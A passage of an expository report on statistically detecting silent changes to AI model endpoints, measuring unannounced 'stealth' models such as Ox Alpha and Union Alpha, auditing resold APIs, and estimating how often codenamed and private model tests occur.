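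| Single-word answers | trusted endpoint or saved answers | 240 answers; at most a few cents | about 90% for a different model | about 9.5% |
| API-TAIL | weights | 200 answers; under $0.16 plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics processor | at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with 10% replaced | at most 6.9% |
| B3IT | saved answers | 15 one-token answers; hourly checks cost about $0.52 a year on cheap endpoints | varies with threshold | varies with threshold |
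| Log-probability tracking | saved log-probabilities | hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices | varies with threshold | varies with threshold |

The power figures are not directly comparable, because each study tested its own set of changes. For a closed model, an observer could start with B3IT for frequent checks and save a larger set of full answers every month or so for model equality testing.

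### Testing every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single audit. Run daily for 30 days on a model that never changes, it gives at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Someone who watches 50 unchanged endpoints this way should expect 75 false alarms a month.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 30 tests, the observer reports a change only if the p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.0017. This reduces the chance of any false alarm in the month to about 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. The table shows the effect on a test that starts with 80% power and whose statistic roughly follows a normal distribution.

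| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days | Power on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 79% | 80% |
| p below 0.0017 | 5% | 33% |
| p below 0.05, then again with fresh answers | 7% | 64% |

Regaining 80% power under the strict rule takes about 2.3 times as many answers a day. But a replacement model usually stays in place, so if one day's test misses it, a later test can still detect it. At 33% power, the first detection takes three days on average, which is an acceptable delay for most purposes.

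Repeating the test after an alarm takes fewer answers overall, since the extra ones are needed only on days with an alarm. For a closed model, the observer has to save enough early answers to reserve some for the second test. Otherwise both tests rely on the same reference set, and an unusual set can make every later day look different. The calculations in the table assume that the tests are independent.

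Stability Monitor, a system from the group Project VAIL, adds up evidence over time instead of judging each day separately. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. They collect 800 very short answers every few hours, and the system turns each answer into a list of numbers. It then measures the distance between the new set and a baseline, and obtains a p-value by shuffling, as in model equality testing. Once the combined evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the newest set the baseline.

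An observer can combine evidence from daily tests using e-values, which are numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. A simple formula for converting a p-value into an e-value is e = 1 ÷ (2√p), which gives 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.7 for a p-value of 0.5. If each day's test is valid whatever happened before, the observer can multiply the daily e-values and report a change when the product reaches 20. The chance of ever making a false report is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Two days in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would be enough (5 × 5 = 25), while ordinary days lower the product.

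In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how many of its alarms on live endpoints reflect real changes. The method also needs far more requests than B3IT, at 4,800 a day for a check every four hours.

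### Innocent causes of a detected change

Even a correct alarm shows only that the answers changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) points out that the data returned with an answer do not show what happened on the server, so an outsider can measure instability but not explain it.

| Cause | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed | whether the host's other models changed on the same day |
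| Server load | servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects rounding | whether the difference depends on the time of day |
| Numerical precision | a host stores the same weights with fewer digits | whether other hosts of the model changed too |
| System prompt | Mei and colleagues found that API-TAIL flagged a host that adds its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones | whether the token count for a fixed prompt has changed |
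| Routing between models | GPT-5's router | whether the answers fall into two distinct groups |
| Sampling settings | when Mei and colleagues stopped allowing for penalties on repeated words, false alarms on the developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% | whether the difference remains when every available setting is fixed |
| Formatting | Zhu and colleagues traced an alarm from the MMD test to a missing space at the start of each answer | whether it remains after cleaning up the text |

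Some of these changes still matter to users. In 2025, the system prompt for the version of Grok on X was altered in three incidents. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Users got a noticeably different product each time, but an observer would have been wrong to report a new model.

Ordinary chat apps are harder to test than APIs because the user usually cannot set the temperature or see the system prompt. The app may also remember earlier conversations, which a tester can avoid by using a fresh account with memory switched off.

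### Changed answers and changed ability

A statistical test can detect changes that make no practical difference. A model that now returns "47" instead of "42" when asked for a random number may be just as good at programming as before. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.392).

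A negative result has limits too, because a test based on continuing Wikipedia paragraphs may miss a change that mainly affects code. In the Llama audit, prompts that asked for code or for help with a task exposed more mismatches than the Wikipedia prompts. An observer who cares about a particular ability should include prompts that use it, and should measure the ability directly before reporting that it has changed.

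### The audit of shadow APIs

An audit of "shadow APIs" shows the gap between identity and ability particularly clearly. These services resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer them, without documenting where the access comes from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three of the services against the developers' official APIs.

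Three services offered eight models each, and 11 of these 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed an identity check that used the LLMmap classifier. The paper's abstract describes the 45.83% as a share of "fingerprint tests", but the results show that it is a share of endpoints. A separate set of model equality tests compared the endpoints with the official APIs on four benchmarks, and 40 of the 66 tests found a difference.

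For seven of the 11 endpoints that failed, the closest match was another model from the same developer. For the other four, it was a different developer's model. In four of the seven same-developer cases, the match was larger or newer than the model on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would save nothing by making that substitution deliberately, so not all the failures were cases of a cheap model sold as an expensive one.

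Two of those four sold GPT-5, but LLMmap matched them to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, far better than a model that small should. Their answers may well have differed from GPT-5's, but LLMmap probably picked the wrong replacement. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so false flags are unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures, although the trial covered only three models.

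For Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, all three services passed the identity check, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official API. This may be because the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. An identity check alone would have missed this failure, which mattered far more to users than most of the mismatches.

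The audit covered three services at a single point in time, so it does not show how common substitution is among resellers or whether any of these endpoints had changed since they opened.

### When users notice first

In August 2025, users of Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic said the following month that it had at first struggled to distinguish these complaints from ordinary feedback. It eventually found three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window, affecting 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% at its peak. Chauvin and colleagues note that the problems remained undetected for weeks.

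A small daily test would probably have missed the early stage. If each request had a 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, a daily check of 15 requests would have included at least one affected answer on only 11% of days. An observer would have needed nearly 2,000 requests to be 95% sure of collecting at least ten affected answers. Claude's users were sending far more requests than that, on a much wider range of tasks.

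Users complain about a model even when it hasn't changed, because they remember good answers, try harder tasks or have a run of bad luck. An observer can use their complaints to choose which model and kinds of request to test, then compare new answers with ones saved before the complaints began.

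## Measuring what an unannounced model can do

A stealth model may stay online for only a few days, so observers need a test ready before it appears if they want to measure its abilities. Riley reported in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) that OpenRouter told users free access to Ox Alpha would end on 24 August 2026, four days after it began, while OpenCode promised a week of free access.

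### Preparing the test

The observer chooses the tasks, the known models to compare and the scoring rule in advance, and publishes a hash of the plan so readers can tell if anyone later drops the tasks on which the new model did badly. Tasks that a program can grade are best, because grading by hand is slow and a grader may favour the mystery model. A good example is DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks from the company Datacurve. According to the research group Epoch AI, the tasks are written from scratch, and a program checks how the finished software behaves rather than whether it resembles a particular solution.

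Settings can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* reports that the model scores 32 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, at maximum reasoning effort but only 23 at low effort. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports a score of 28 at maximum effort for the model previously known as Ox Alpha. An observer who compared Ox Alpha at maximum effort with GLM-5.3 at low effort would therefore have wrongly ranked Ox Alpha higher. To avoid this, the observer fixes the effort level, the token and time limits, and the harness, which is the program that gives the model its tasks and carries out its commands. Composite (2026), a company that makes office software, publishes the token budget, effort level and serving route beside every score on its benchmark.

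The observer should test known models on the same days and with the same harness as the unannounced model, because published scores usually come from a different set-up. These should include the strongest public model and, if the observer suspects which model family the unannounced model belongs to, the latest public model in that family. The observer should also save the complete answers so that others can regrade them after the endpoint is gone.

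The observer should send nothing confidential to the endpoint, including customer code, personal data and passwords. OpenRouter's page for Ox Alpha ruled out training on users' prompts, but Riley found that the platform's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, evaluation and improvement, so the observer should assume the less protective terms apply. As in an arena, private test questions may reach the developer, so it makes sense to save some for testing the released model.

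### How many tasks are enough

A score is an estimate based on a sample of tasks. If a model solves a share p of n independently chosen tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 60% on 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 9.6 percentage points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

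The formula is unreliable for very small samples. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 49% to 94% for a model that solves eight of ten tasks.

Comparing two models takes more tasks, because both scores are uncertain. If each model gets its own random sample, the number of tasks needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to 80% power. For true success rates of 60% and 65%, n is 7.84 × 0.4675 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 tasks for each model.

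Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number considerably. Some tasks are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, so only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help to tell them apart. In this invented example, two models attempt the same 100 tasks.

| | Known model solves | Known model fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model solves | 55 | 15 |
| New model fails | 5 | 25 |

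The new model scores 70% and the known one 60%. If the models had been tested on separate samples of tasks, the margin of error on this 10-point difference would be 13 points, so the two might be equally good. Because they were tested on the same tasks, the margin is 8.5 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An exact test supports the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 tasks on which their results differ would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 15 to 5 would occur only 4% of the time.

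If the models disagree on a share s of the tasks and their true success rates differ by δ, the number of paired tasks needed for 80% power is

n = 7.84 × (s − δ²) ÷ δ².

For a difference of 5 points, n is about 620 if the models disagree on 20% of tasks and about 310 if they disagree on 10%. Pairing does not reduce n if the two models' successes are independent across tasks. They then disagree on 47% of tasks, and the formula gives the same 1,470 as before.

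Repeating each task helps less than adding new ones. DeepSWE's leaderboard runs every task four times, which averages out some of the luck in a model's answers. But running ten tasks four times each does not make those ten more representative. The run-to-run confidence interval that Epoch AI records with these scores does not cover the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Time also limits how many tasks an observer can run. GLM-5.3-Flash took 42.7 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' index. At that pace, with ten tasks running at once, 1,470 tasks would take more than four days and 620 would take less than two. A single observer can therefore hope to detect a 10-point gap during a short preview, but will often be unable to establish a 5-point gap.

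### Ox Alpha's first scores

The developer Ben Davis tried Ox Alpha on ten DeepSWE tasks and got a score above 80%. Davis reported 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, and warned that scores on such a small subset have high variance. On 21 August the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn nevertheless ran a headline saying that the mystery model had beaten GPT-5.6 and Claude in a programming test.

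The rivals' scores cannot come from one attempt at each of ten tasks, because they are not multiples of 10%. They would fit four attempts at each task, since 26 successes out of 40 is 65% and 21 is 52.5%. Davis may have taken them from leaderboard data, in which case Ox Alpha's score and its rivals' may be based on different numbers of attempts.

Davis then ran the full set, and Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at what appears to be medium effort. Z.ai measured 63.4% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE in its own test after the launch, according to Qubrid's *GLM-5.3-Flash benchmarks*.

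Luck could easily have produced the first result. A model that solves 63.4% of tasks in the long run has a 7% chance of solving at least nine out of ten. If twenty people each tried ten different tasks, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of them saw such a score, and that person would have the most exciting result to post.

Another early result was too high for a different reason. 0dev's *Developer Reports Suspiciously High 96% Score for Ox Alpha* describes a developer's test in which the model solved 48 of 50 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, an older public benchmark. The Wilson interval runs from about 86% to 99%, so chance does not explain the gap between this score and the DeepSWE score. The developer suspected that the model had seen the answers in training, because the tasks come from popular public projects such as Django. The score could also be high because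 the 50 tasks were easy.

Independent results after launch were good but not record-breaking. Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3-Flash at 57 on the version of its index then in use, against 60 for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* places GLM-5.3 level with the best open-weight model and a few points behind the leading proprietary ones. The scores of 28 and 32 mentioned earlier come from a later version of the index and cannot be compared with these.

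Ox Alpha's low cost was more unusual than its ability. On the later version, GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.58 per task, while Artificial Analysis put GLM-5.3 at $5.01. The smaller model scored seven-eighths as high as GLM-5.3 at about an eighth of the cost, although it took nearly twice as long. Outsiders could not have measured this cost during the anonymous week because access was free.

### Union Alpha

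OpenRouter called Union Alpha "frontier-level" but published no benchmark results, so the first scores came from users. AI前线 collected some of them. One user reported 74 on DeepSWE, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and around 50% on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work. Mike Gannotti and colleagues ran 157 tests of their own. Union Alpha passed 136, a version of Qwen running on their own machine passed 137, and a preview of Hy4 passed 132.

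Those 157 tests cannot rank the three models. Even if Union Alpha had passed every test that Hy4 passed plus four more, two equally good models would produce a result that lopsided by chance one time in eight.

OpenRouter later named Unbiased's Pareto as the product behind Union Alpha. Pareto runs several existing models on each request and combines their work into one answer, according to the model catalogue of Puter, a platform for software developers. An unsigned website called Union Alpha had described the product the same way while the maker's name was still secret.

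This could explain why users' attempts to identify it pointed to so many different models. Different people matched its token counts to Llama 3, Qwen and GLM, and one noticed that the count changed when they repeated the same input. The same person got it to name ChatGPT and OpenAI as its origin. If the system included models from several companies, more than one of these clues could have been genuine. Unbiased may also have disguised the counts, as that user suspected.

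Unbiased's own figures for Pareto 26.9, the September version, are 74 on DeepSWE and 51 on Terminal-Bench 4, which agree with the early reports. This may not be independent confirmation, because the users who posted the early numbers may have got them from the company. The system matched the best models of the time on DeepSWE but was behind them on Terminal-Bench and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The description "frontier-level" was therefore defensible for one kind of programming test, but not for the "broad range of general-purpose tasks" that OpenRouter advertised.

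Puter lists only one score from outside the company, and it is for a later version, Pareto 26.10. That version scored 68.6 on a search test by the company Parallel, and 34.8 when it could not search. Neither figure measures how good Union Alpha was at programming in September.

Early estimates of Union Alpha's cost were probably too low. The unsigned website listed an expected price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. It put the cost of a Terminal-Bench task at about $1.50, compared with $4 for GPT-6 Astra at high effort. Puter lists Pareto 26.9 at $2.50 and $7.50, five times the expected price. If the website used the expected price to estimate the task cost, the actual cost would have been about $7.50, more than GPT-6 Astra's.

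### What distorts the scores

Most problems with short tests make a model look weaker than it is. An outsider has a few days to find the instructions, tools and effort level that suit the model, while the developer may have spent months. DeepSeek, for instance, recommends its own harness for its V4.1 Flash model, but testers can't look up a recommended harness if they don't know who made the model. A low score in a preview therefore shows how the model performed with that set-up, and its best performance may be considerably higher.

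Heavy load can have the same effect. One user of Union Alpha reported that it kept thinking and never returned an answer. If the observer counts time-outs as failures, the score partly measures how busy the servers were. If the observer leaves them out, the hardest tasks may disappear from the sample because they take longest. It is better to publish both figures and to run a known model through the same platform to see whether it fails too.

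Hidden instructions could change a score in either direction. Nobody outside Z.ai knows what effect Ox Alpha's had, if any.

Leaked test answers raise scores. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that some models had been doing too well on easier and possibly leaked tasks. DeepSWE is also harder, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much leaked answers raised the older score. Testing on new tasks reduces the effect of leaks. Arena rankings can also be inflated, because developers choose which of their variants to publish.

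Finally, the product on sale may not be the system the observer tested. Unbiased can change the mix of models behind Pareto between releases. It reported 74 on DeepSWE for version 26.9 and 69.9 for the 26.10 preview, which costs less than half as much per token. Part of the difference in scores may come from a change in the benchmark's version. An observer should repeat the same tasks on the released model before applying the preview's score to it.

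### New, leading and dangerous

A model can be new to the public without being better than the best public model, and it can be harmless or dangerous in either case. Reports on anonymous models often don't distinguish between being new, being better and being dangerous.

Evidence that something is new comes from catalogues and fingerprints, and a high score adds little. Union Alpha was a new service, but Unbiased could have built it entirely from models that were already available. OpenRouter's *Fusion beats frontier* reports the platform's own experiments, in which combinations of public models sometimes outscored single models. A strong result from an anonymous endpoint therefore doesn't prove that anyone has trained a stronger model.

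An observer can show that an unannounced model leads only if it beats the best public model on the same tasks, with both at their best settings, by more than the margin of error. The claim should name the ability and the date. Neither Ox Alpha nor Union Alpha met this standard for general ability.

General scores are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk but released those of GLM-5.3-Flash, although the two models were only three points apart on the index. Mistral Large 4 scored a modest 62% on DeepSWE in its developer's own tests but solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. A new model that also solved 93% would be good at such exercises, but not unusually good.

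Outsiders can run some tests related to dangerous abilities, but the most informative ones need expertise, secrecy or the developer's help.

| Area | What an outside observer can test | What needs a specialist or government evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | public hacking exercises on an isolated machine | attacks on realistic networks; searches for unknown flaws in important software |
| Biological and chemical weapons | published multiple-choice questions about related science | expert review of sensitive instructions; laboratory trials of whether the model helps novices |
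| Acting without supervision | long software tasks in a sealed environment | attempts to evade the developer's own monitoring |
| Safeguards | whether the model refuses plainly harmful requests | the model's abilities with its safeguards removed |

A high score on the outsider's tests is a reason to ask for the specialist's tests. A low score does not show that the model lacks the capability, because it may have refused to answer or may need better tools. The outsider should not try to resolve this uncertainty by asking for real weapon instructions, since a successful test would leave a dangerous document in the archive.

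Anonymity also hinders specialist testing, because a government evaluator cannot safely send secret questions about weapons to an unidentified company that may keep every prompt. Before running these tests, the evaluator has to find out who is running the model, either from the platform or from the developer, and arrange private access.

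## Estimating how often it happens

Since April 2025, OpenRouter has hosted about one codenamed model launch a month. Arenas have hosted far more anonymous models. The published totals are hard to compare because they count different things. Nobody has published a count of silent changes, regional tests or partner access.

Xi lists 20 stealth releases from 2025 and 2026, by nine developers on three channels. At least two of them, Big Pickle and the earlier Code Supernova, were on OpenCode. Xi built the list from platform records and archived pages, so it probably misses models that appear in neither.

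The arena's own figures are much larger. Around its second anniversary in April 2025, LMArena (2025) reported more than 400 models and more than 300 pre-release evaluations. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts 400 public models "as well as" the pre-release tests, which indicates that the 400 excludes the 300. That is about three private tests for every four public models. Over two years, 300 tests average 12 or 13 a month. If they all took place after LMSYS published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, the rate is about 21 a month. However, these figures count tests, and a developer may test dozens of variants before releasing one product.

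### Recounting OpenRouter's codenames

*What Are Stealth Models?*, a post by the programming-tool company GitKraken, counted 19 stealth models on OpenRouter shortly after Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha, and put the number never identified at eight. The total of 19 is right, but the post names the makers of 12, which would leave seven. Three of those seven have also been identified. Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha turned out to be versions of GPT-4.1, and Xi records Owl Alpha as confirmed to be LongCat-2.0. Only four of the 19 therefore had no confirmed maker.

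GitKraken suggests that companies can quietly drop a model that disappoints them. Four unexplained models are weaker evidence of this than eight, especially since an improved version replaced one of the four, Horizon Alpha, two days later.

OpenRouter lists 18 codenamed models from April 2025 to April 2026 in its main catalogue, and four more on its separate stealth page. The table covers all 22 up to 8 November 2026. The announcement date is the day the developer launched the named model or claimed the anonymous one.

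| Codename | Listed | Model, developer and country | Announced | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | 2 Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 family, OpenAI, US | 14 Apr 2025 | 12 |
| Optimus Alpha | 10 Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 family, OpenAI, US | 14 Apr 2025 | 4 |
| Cypher Alpha | 1 Jul 2025 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| Horizon Alpha | 30 Jul 2025 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| Horizon Beta | 1 Aug 2025 | unconfirmed | – | – |
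| Sonoma Sky Alpha, Sonoma Dusk Alpha | 5 Sep 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, xAI, US | 19 Sep 2025 | 14 |
| Andromeda Alpha | 21 Oct 2025 | Nemotron Nano 2 VL, Nvidia, US | 28 Oct 2025 | 7 |
| Polaris Alpha | 6 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1, OpenAI, US | 12 Nov 2025 | 6 |
| Sherlock Think Alpha, Sherlock Dash Alpha | 15 Nov 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast, xAI, US | 19 Nov 2025 | 4 |
| Bert-Nebulon Alpha | 24 Nov 2025 | Mistral Large 3, Mistral, France | 2 Dec 2025 | 8 |
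| Pony Alpha | 6 Feb 2026 | GLM-5, Zhipu (Z.ai), China | 11 Feb 2026 | 5 |
| Aurora Alpha | 9 Feb 2026 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| Hunter Alpha, Healer Alpha | 11 Mar 2026 | MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2-Omni, Xiaomi, China | 18 Mar 2026 | 7 |
| Elephant Alpha | 13 Apr 2026 | Ling-2.6-flash, Ant Group, China | exact date unknown | – |
| Owl Alpha | 28 Apr 2026 | LongCat-2.0, Meituan, China | exact date unknown | – |
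| Ox Alpha | 20 Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai, China | 26 Aug 2026 | 6 |
| Union Alpha | 16 Sep 2026 | Pareto, Unbiased, country unknown | exact date unknown | – |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 Sep 2026 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash, MiniMax, China | exact date unknown | – |
| Crouton Alpha | 3 Nov 2026 | anonymous on 8 November | – | – |

Seventeen of the 22 codenames have a confirmed maker. Outsiders have proposed makers for some of the others. The essay *stealth models*, for instance, groups Horizon with OpenAI's other astronomical names. A naming habit is weak evidence, and a rival could easily copy it.

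For the 13 codenames with both dates, the median time to the announcement is seven days. That figure leaves out the models that stayed anonymous longest. Excluding Crouton Alpha, whose preview was still running, there are 21 codenames. Four have no confirmed maker, and another four have a known maker but no exact announcement date. If the four unconfirmed models count as the longest cases, the median for all 21 is between seven and 12 days, depending on the missing dates. An observer therefore usually has a week or two in which attributing a model could give the public new information.

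All nine 2025 codenames with a confirmed maker came from American or French companies. Of the eight confirmed in 2026, seven came from Chinese companies and one came from Unbiased. American companies may have stopped using OpenRouter's programme or moved their tests elsewhere. They may also have made Aurora Alpha or Crouton Alpha.

The 22 codenames count as 19 launches because, on three occasions, two appeared on the same day. OpenRouter described Quasar Alpha as the first unreleased model it had opened to all its users, so the count starts when the programme did. Nineteen launches in just over 19 months averages about one a month, but they were unevenly spread. None appeared between 28 April and 20 August 2026, and then four appeared in eleven weeks.

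A few models can still reach many people. Hunter Alpha processed more than 160 billion tokens in its first few days, according to the news report on LexisNexis. Crouton Alpha's entry on OpenRouter's stealth page showed 1.04 trillion tokens in early November, within days of its listing.

Anyone repeating this recount will need more than the catalogue's short descriptions to learn who made each model, because the descriptions name the real model for only seven of the 22 codenames. Ox Alpha's description still listed its provider as anonymous in November, ten weeks after Z.ai claimed the model.

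### Private variants in the arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count the anonymous models in Chatbot Arena from outside. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on that leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, their program took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It worked in four steps.

1. Ask both models who they are, for example with "Who are you? Respond with only your name and who trained you."
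2. Ask something that any two models should answer alike, such as the capital of England.
3. Vote for a tie.
4. Record each model's label and its answers.

The arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should have had little effect on the rankings.

Singh and colleagues then assigned each label to a developer based on how the model had identified itself. Meta's Llama was named 73 times in responses from "kronus" and once in those from "unicorn-engine-4". Responses from Amazon's "raspberry" usually didn't reveal the model's identity but named Amazon three times.

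They found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard. About 500 more battles on the arena's leaderboard for image tasks revealed another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. Fourteen codenames remained unidentified. Three of these, "dasher", "dancer" and "prancer", are names of Santa's reindeer, which suggests that the three models came from the same developer.

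A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence, as Ox Alpha and Hunter Alpha showed. In the study, five labels belonged to the arena's experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another model, and their answers identified them as OpenAI or Google models. Singh and colleagues recognized the routers from the labels' names. A model whose answers identify it as Llama could likewise be another company's product built on Meta's open weights. The count for Meta is more believable than any single answer because so many of the labels in it appeared shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Arena disputed much of the study in its reply, but not the figure of 27.

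The study's overall total is less certain. The text gives 64 identified private models from ten providers, but the published list, which includes the image leaderboard, has 80 entries, counting the five routers.

Both figures probably miss some models. A label shown in 1% of battles for a single day had a 22% chance of not appearing in any of 150 battles. The list contains six of Cohere's models, but Arena counted nine that it had helped Cohere test since January. The other three may have arrived after March, or the program may have missed them.

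The number of labels, however, is much higher than the number of new products. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one unnamed provider testing 27 private variants before making one model public.

### Why developers enter so many variants

Arena scores depend partly on chance, so the best of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

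The margin of error on each score was about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. A developer can move up a few places by submitting the same model twice and publishing the higher score, but this adds only about six points on average. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, with nine models ranked between them, scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

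Singh and colleagues also simulated what happens with more variants, and here the revised paper contradicts itself. A summary of the findings puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants. The main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points for 20 variants. More variants cannot produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. The appendix gives the formula

expected gain ≈ √(σ²ₜᵣᵤₑ + σ²ₙₒᵢₛₑ) × √(2 ln N),

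where N is the number of variants, σₜᵣᵤₑ is the spread in their real quality and σₙₒᵢₛₑ is the measurement error, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. With the appendix's example of a 20-point spread in quality, the formula gives 51 points for 20 variants and 45 for ten. The figure of 50 therefore fits, and the 100 is probably left over from an earlier version. Even 50 is somewhat high, because the formula overstates the gain when N is small. An exact calculation for 20 variants gives about 39 points.

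Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a distortion. If all 50 variants are equally good, the formula gives a gain of 18 points and an exact calculation gives 14, which is close to Arena's figure. New votes remove that gain. If the variants differ in quality, a developer that picks the best one keeps most of its advantage. Arena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best models. But it is still an advantage over a competitor who enters only one model, and it may reflect arena voters' preferences more than general ability.

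The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" this, so the earlier rules were evidently unclear on the point. By April 2026, Arena (2026) required developers who wanted a score published at launch to confirm in writing that the released model was identical to the one tested.

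### Estimating what the lists miss

Capture-recapture estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A has *a* models, list B has *b*, and *m* models are on both. If B is a fair sample of all N models, the share of B that also appears on A should be about the same as the share of all models that appear on A:

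m/b ≈ a/N, so N ≈ ab/m.

The OpenRouter codenames up to August 2026 can be used to test the method, because the total is known to be 19. GitKraken names 12 of them, the main text of Xi's paper mentions 15, and ten are on both lists. The estimate is therefore 12 × 15 ÷ 10 = 18, one too low. A common correction for small samples gives (12 + 1)(15 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 = 17.9.

Together the two lists contain 17 names, so the method implies that one model is missing, but two are, Horizon Alpha and Horizon Beta. Both lists probably omit them because neither has a confirmed maker. GitKraken named only identified models, and Xi concentrated on models whose identity was known. When two lists favour the same kind of case, they overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

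Copying between lists also lowers the estimate. Suppose there are 60 anonymous models, of which list A has 20 and list B has 15. Independent lists would share about five, and the estimate would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. If the compiler of list B instead copied six names from list A and found the other nine independently, about three of those nine would also be on list A, so the overlap would rise to nine and the estimate would fall to 33. If the compiler copied all 15 names, the estimate would be 20, the length of list A.

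This is a serious problem for stealth models because most lists draw on the same OpenRouter pages and social media posts. Before using two lists, an observer should find out how each compiler learned of each model and drop the entries that one compiler copied from the other.

Lists that cover different places or periods cause the opposite error. In early 2025, the arena study recorded 94 private labels, including the unidentified ones and the routers. OpenRouter's 22 codenames begin in April of that year. One name, Aurora, is on both lists, but on the arena it was a Meta model for image tasks, and on OpenRouter it was a text model that appeared almost a year later. A program that matched only names would set *m* to 1 and estimate a total of 2,068 models. The correct overlap may well be zero, in which case the basic formula gives no answer.

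The method also cannot estimate the number of models that had no chance of appearing on either list. If a company lets five partners use a model under a confidentiality agreement, that model adds nothing to *a*, *b* or *m*, so the estimate is the same whether there were no such tests last year or 500. A regional test can be almost as hard to detect. For example, 89 days passed before anyone understood the Sydney complaint.

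### Which rates are known

| Kind of deployment | Best available count | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|
| Codenamed launches on OpenRouter | 19 in just over 19 months | close to complete, if OpenRouter has not deleted old entries |
| Codenamed models on OpenCode alone | at least 2 | lower bound |
| Pre-release tests in Chatbot Arena | more than 300 by April 2025 | lower bound from the operator; counts tests, not products |
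| Lasting changes behind a model's name | 8 of 53 monitored endpoints in 23 days | a rate for one sample; only one confirmed change of model |
| Tests in one country, partner access | individual cases | unknown |

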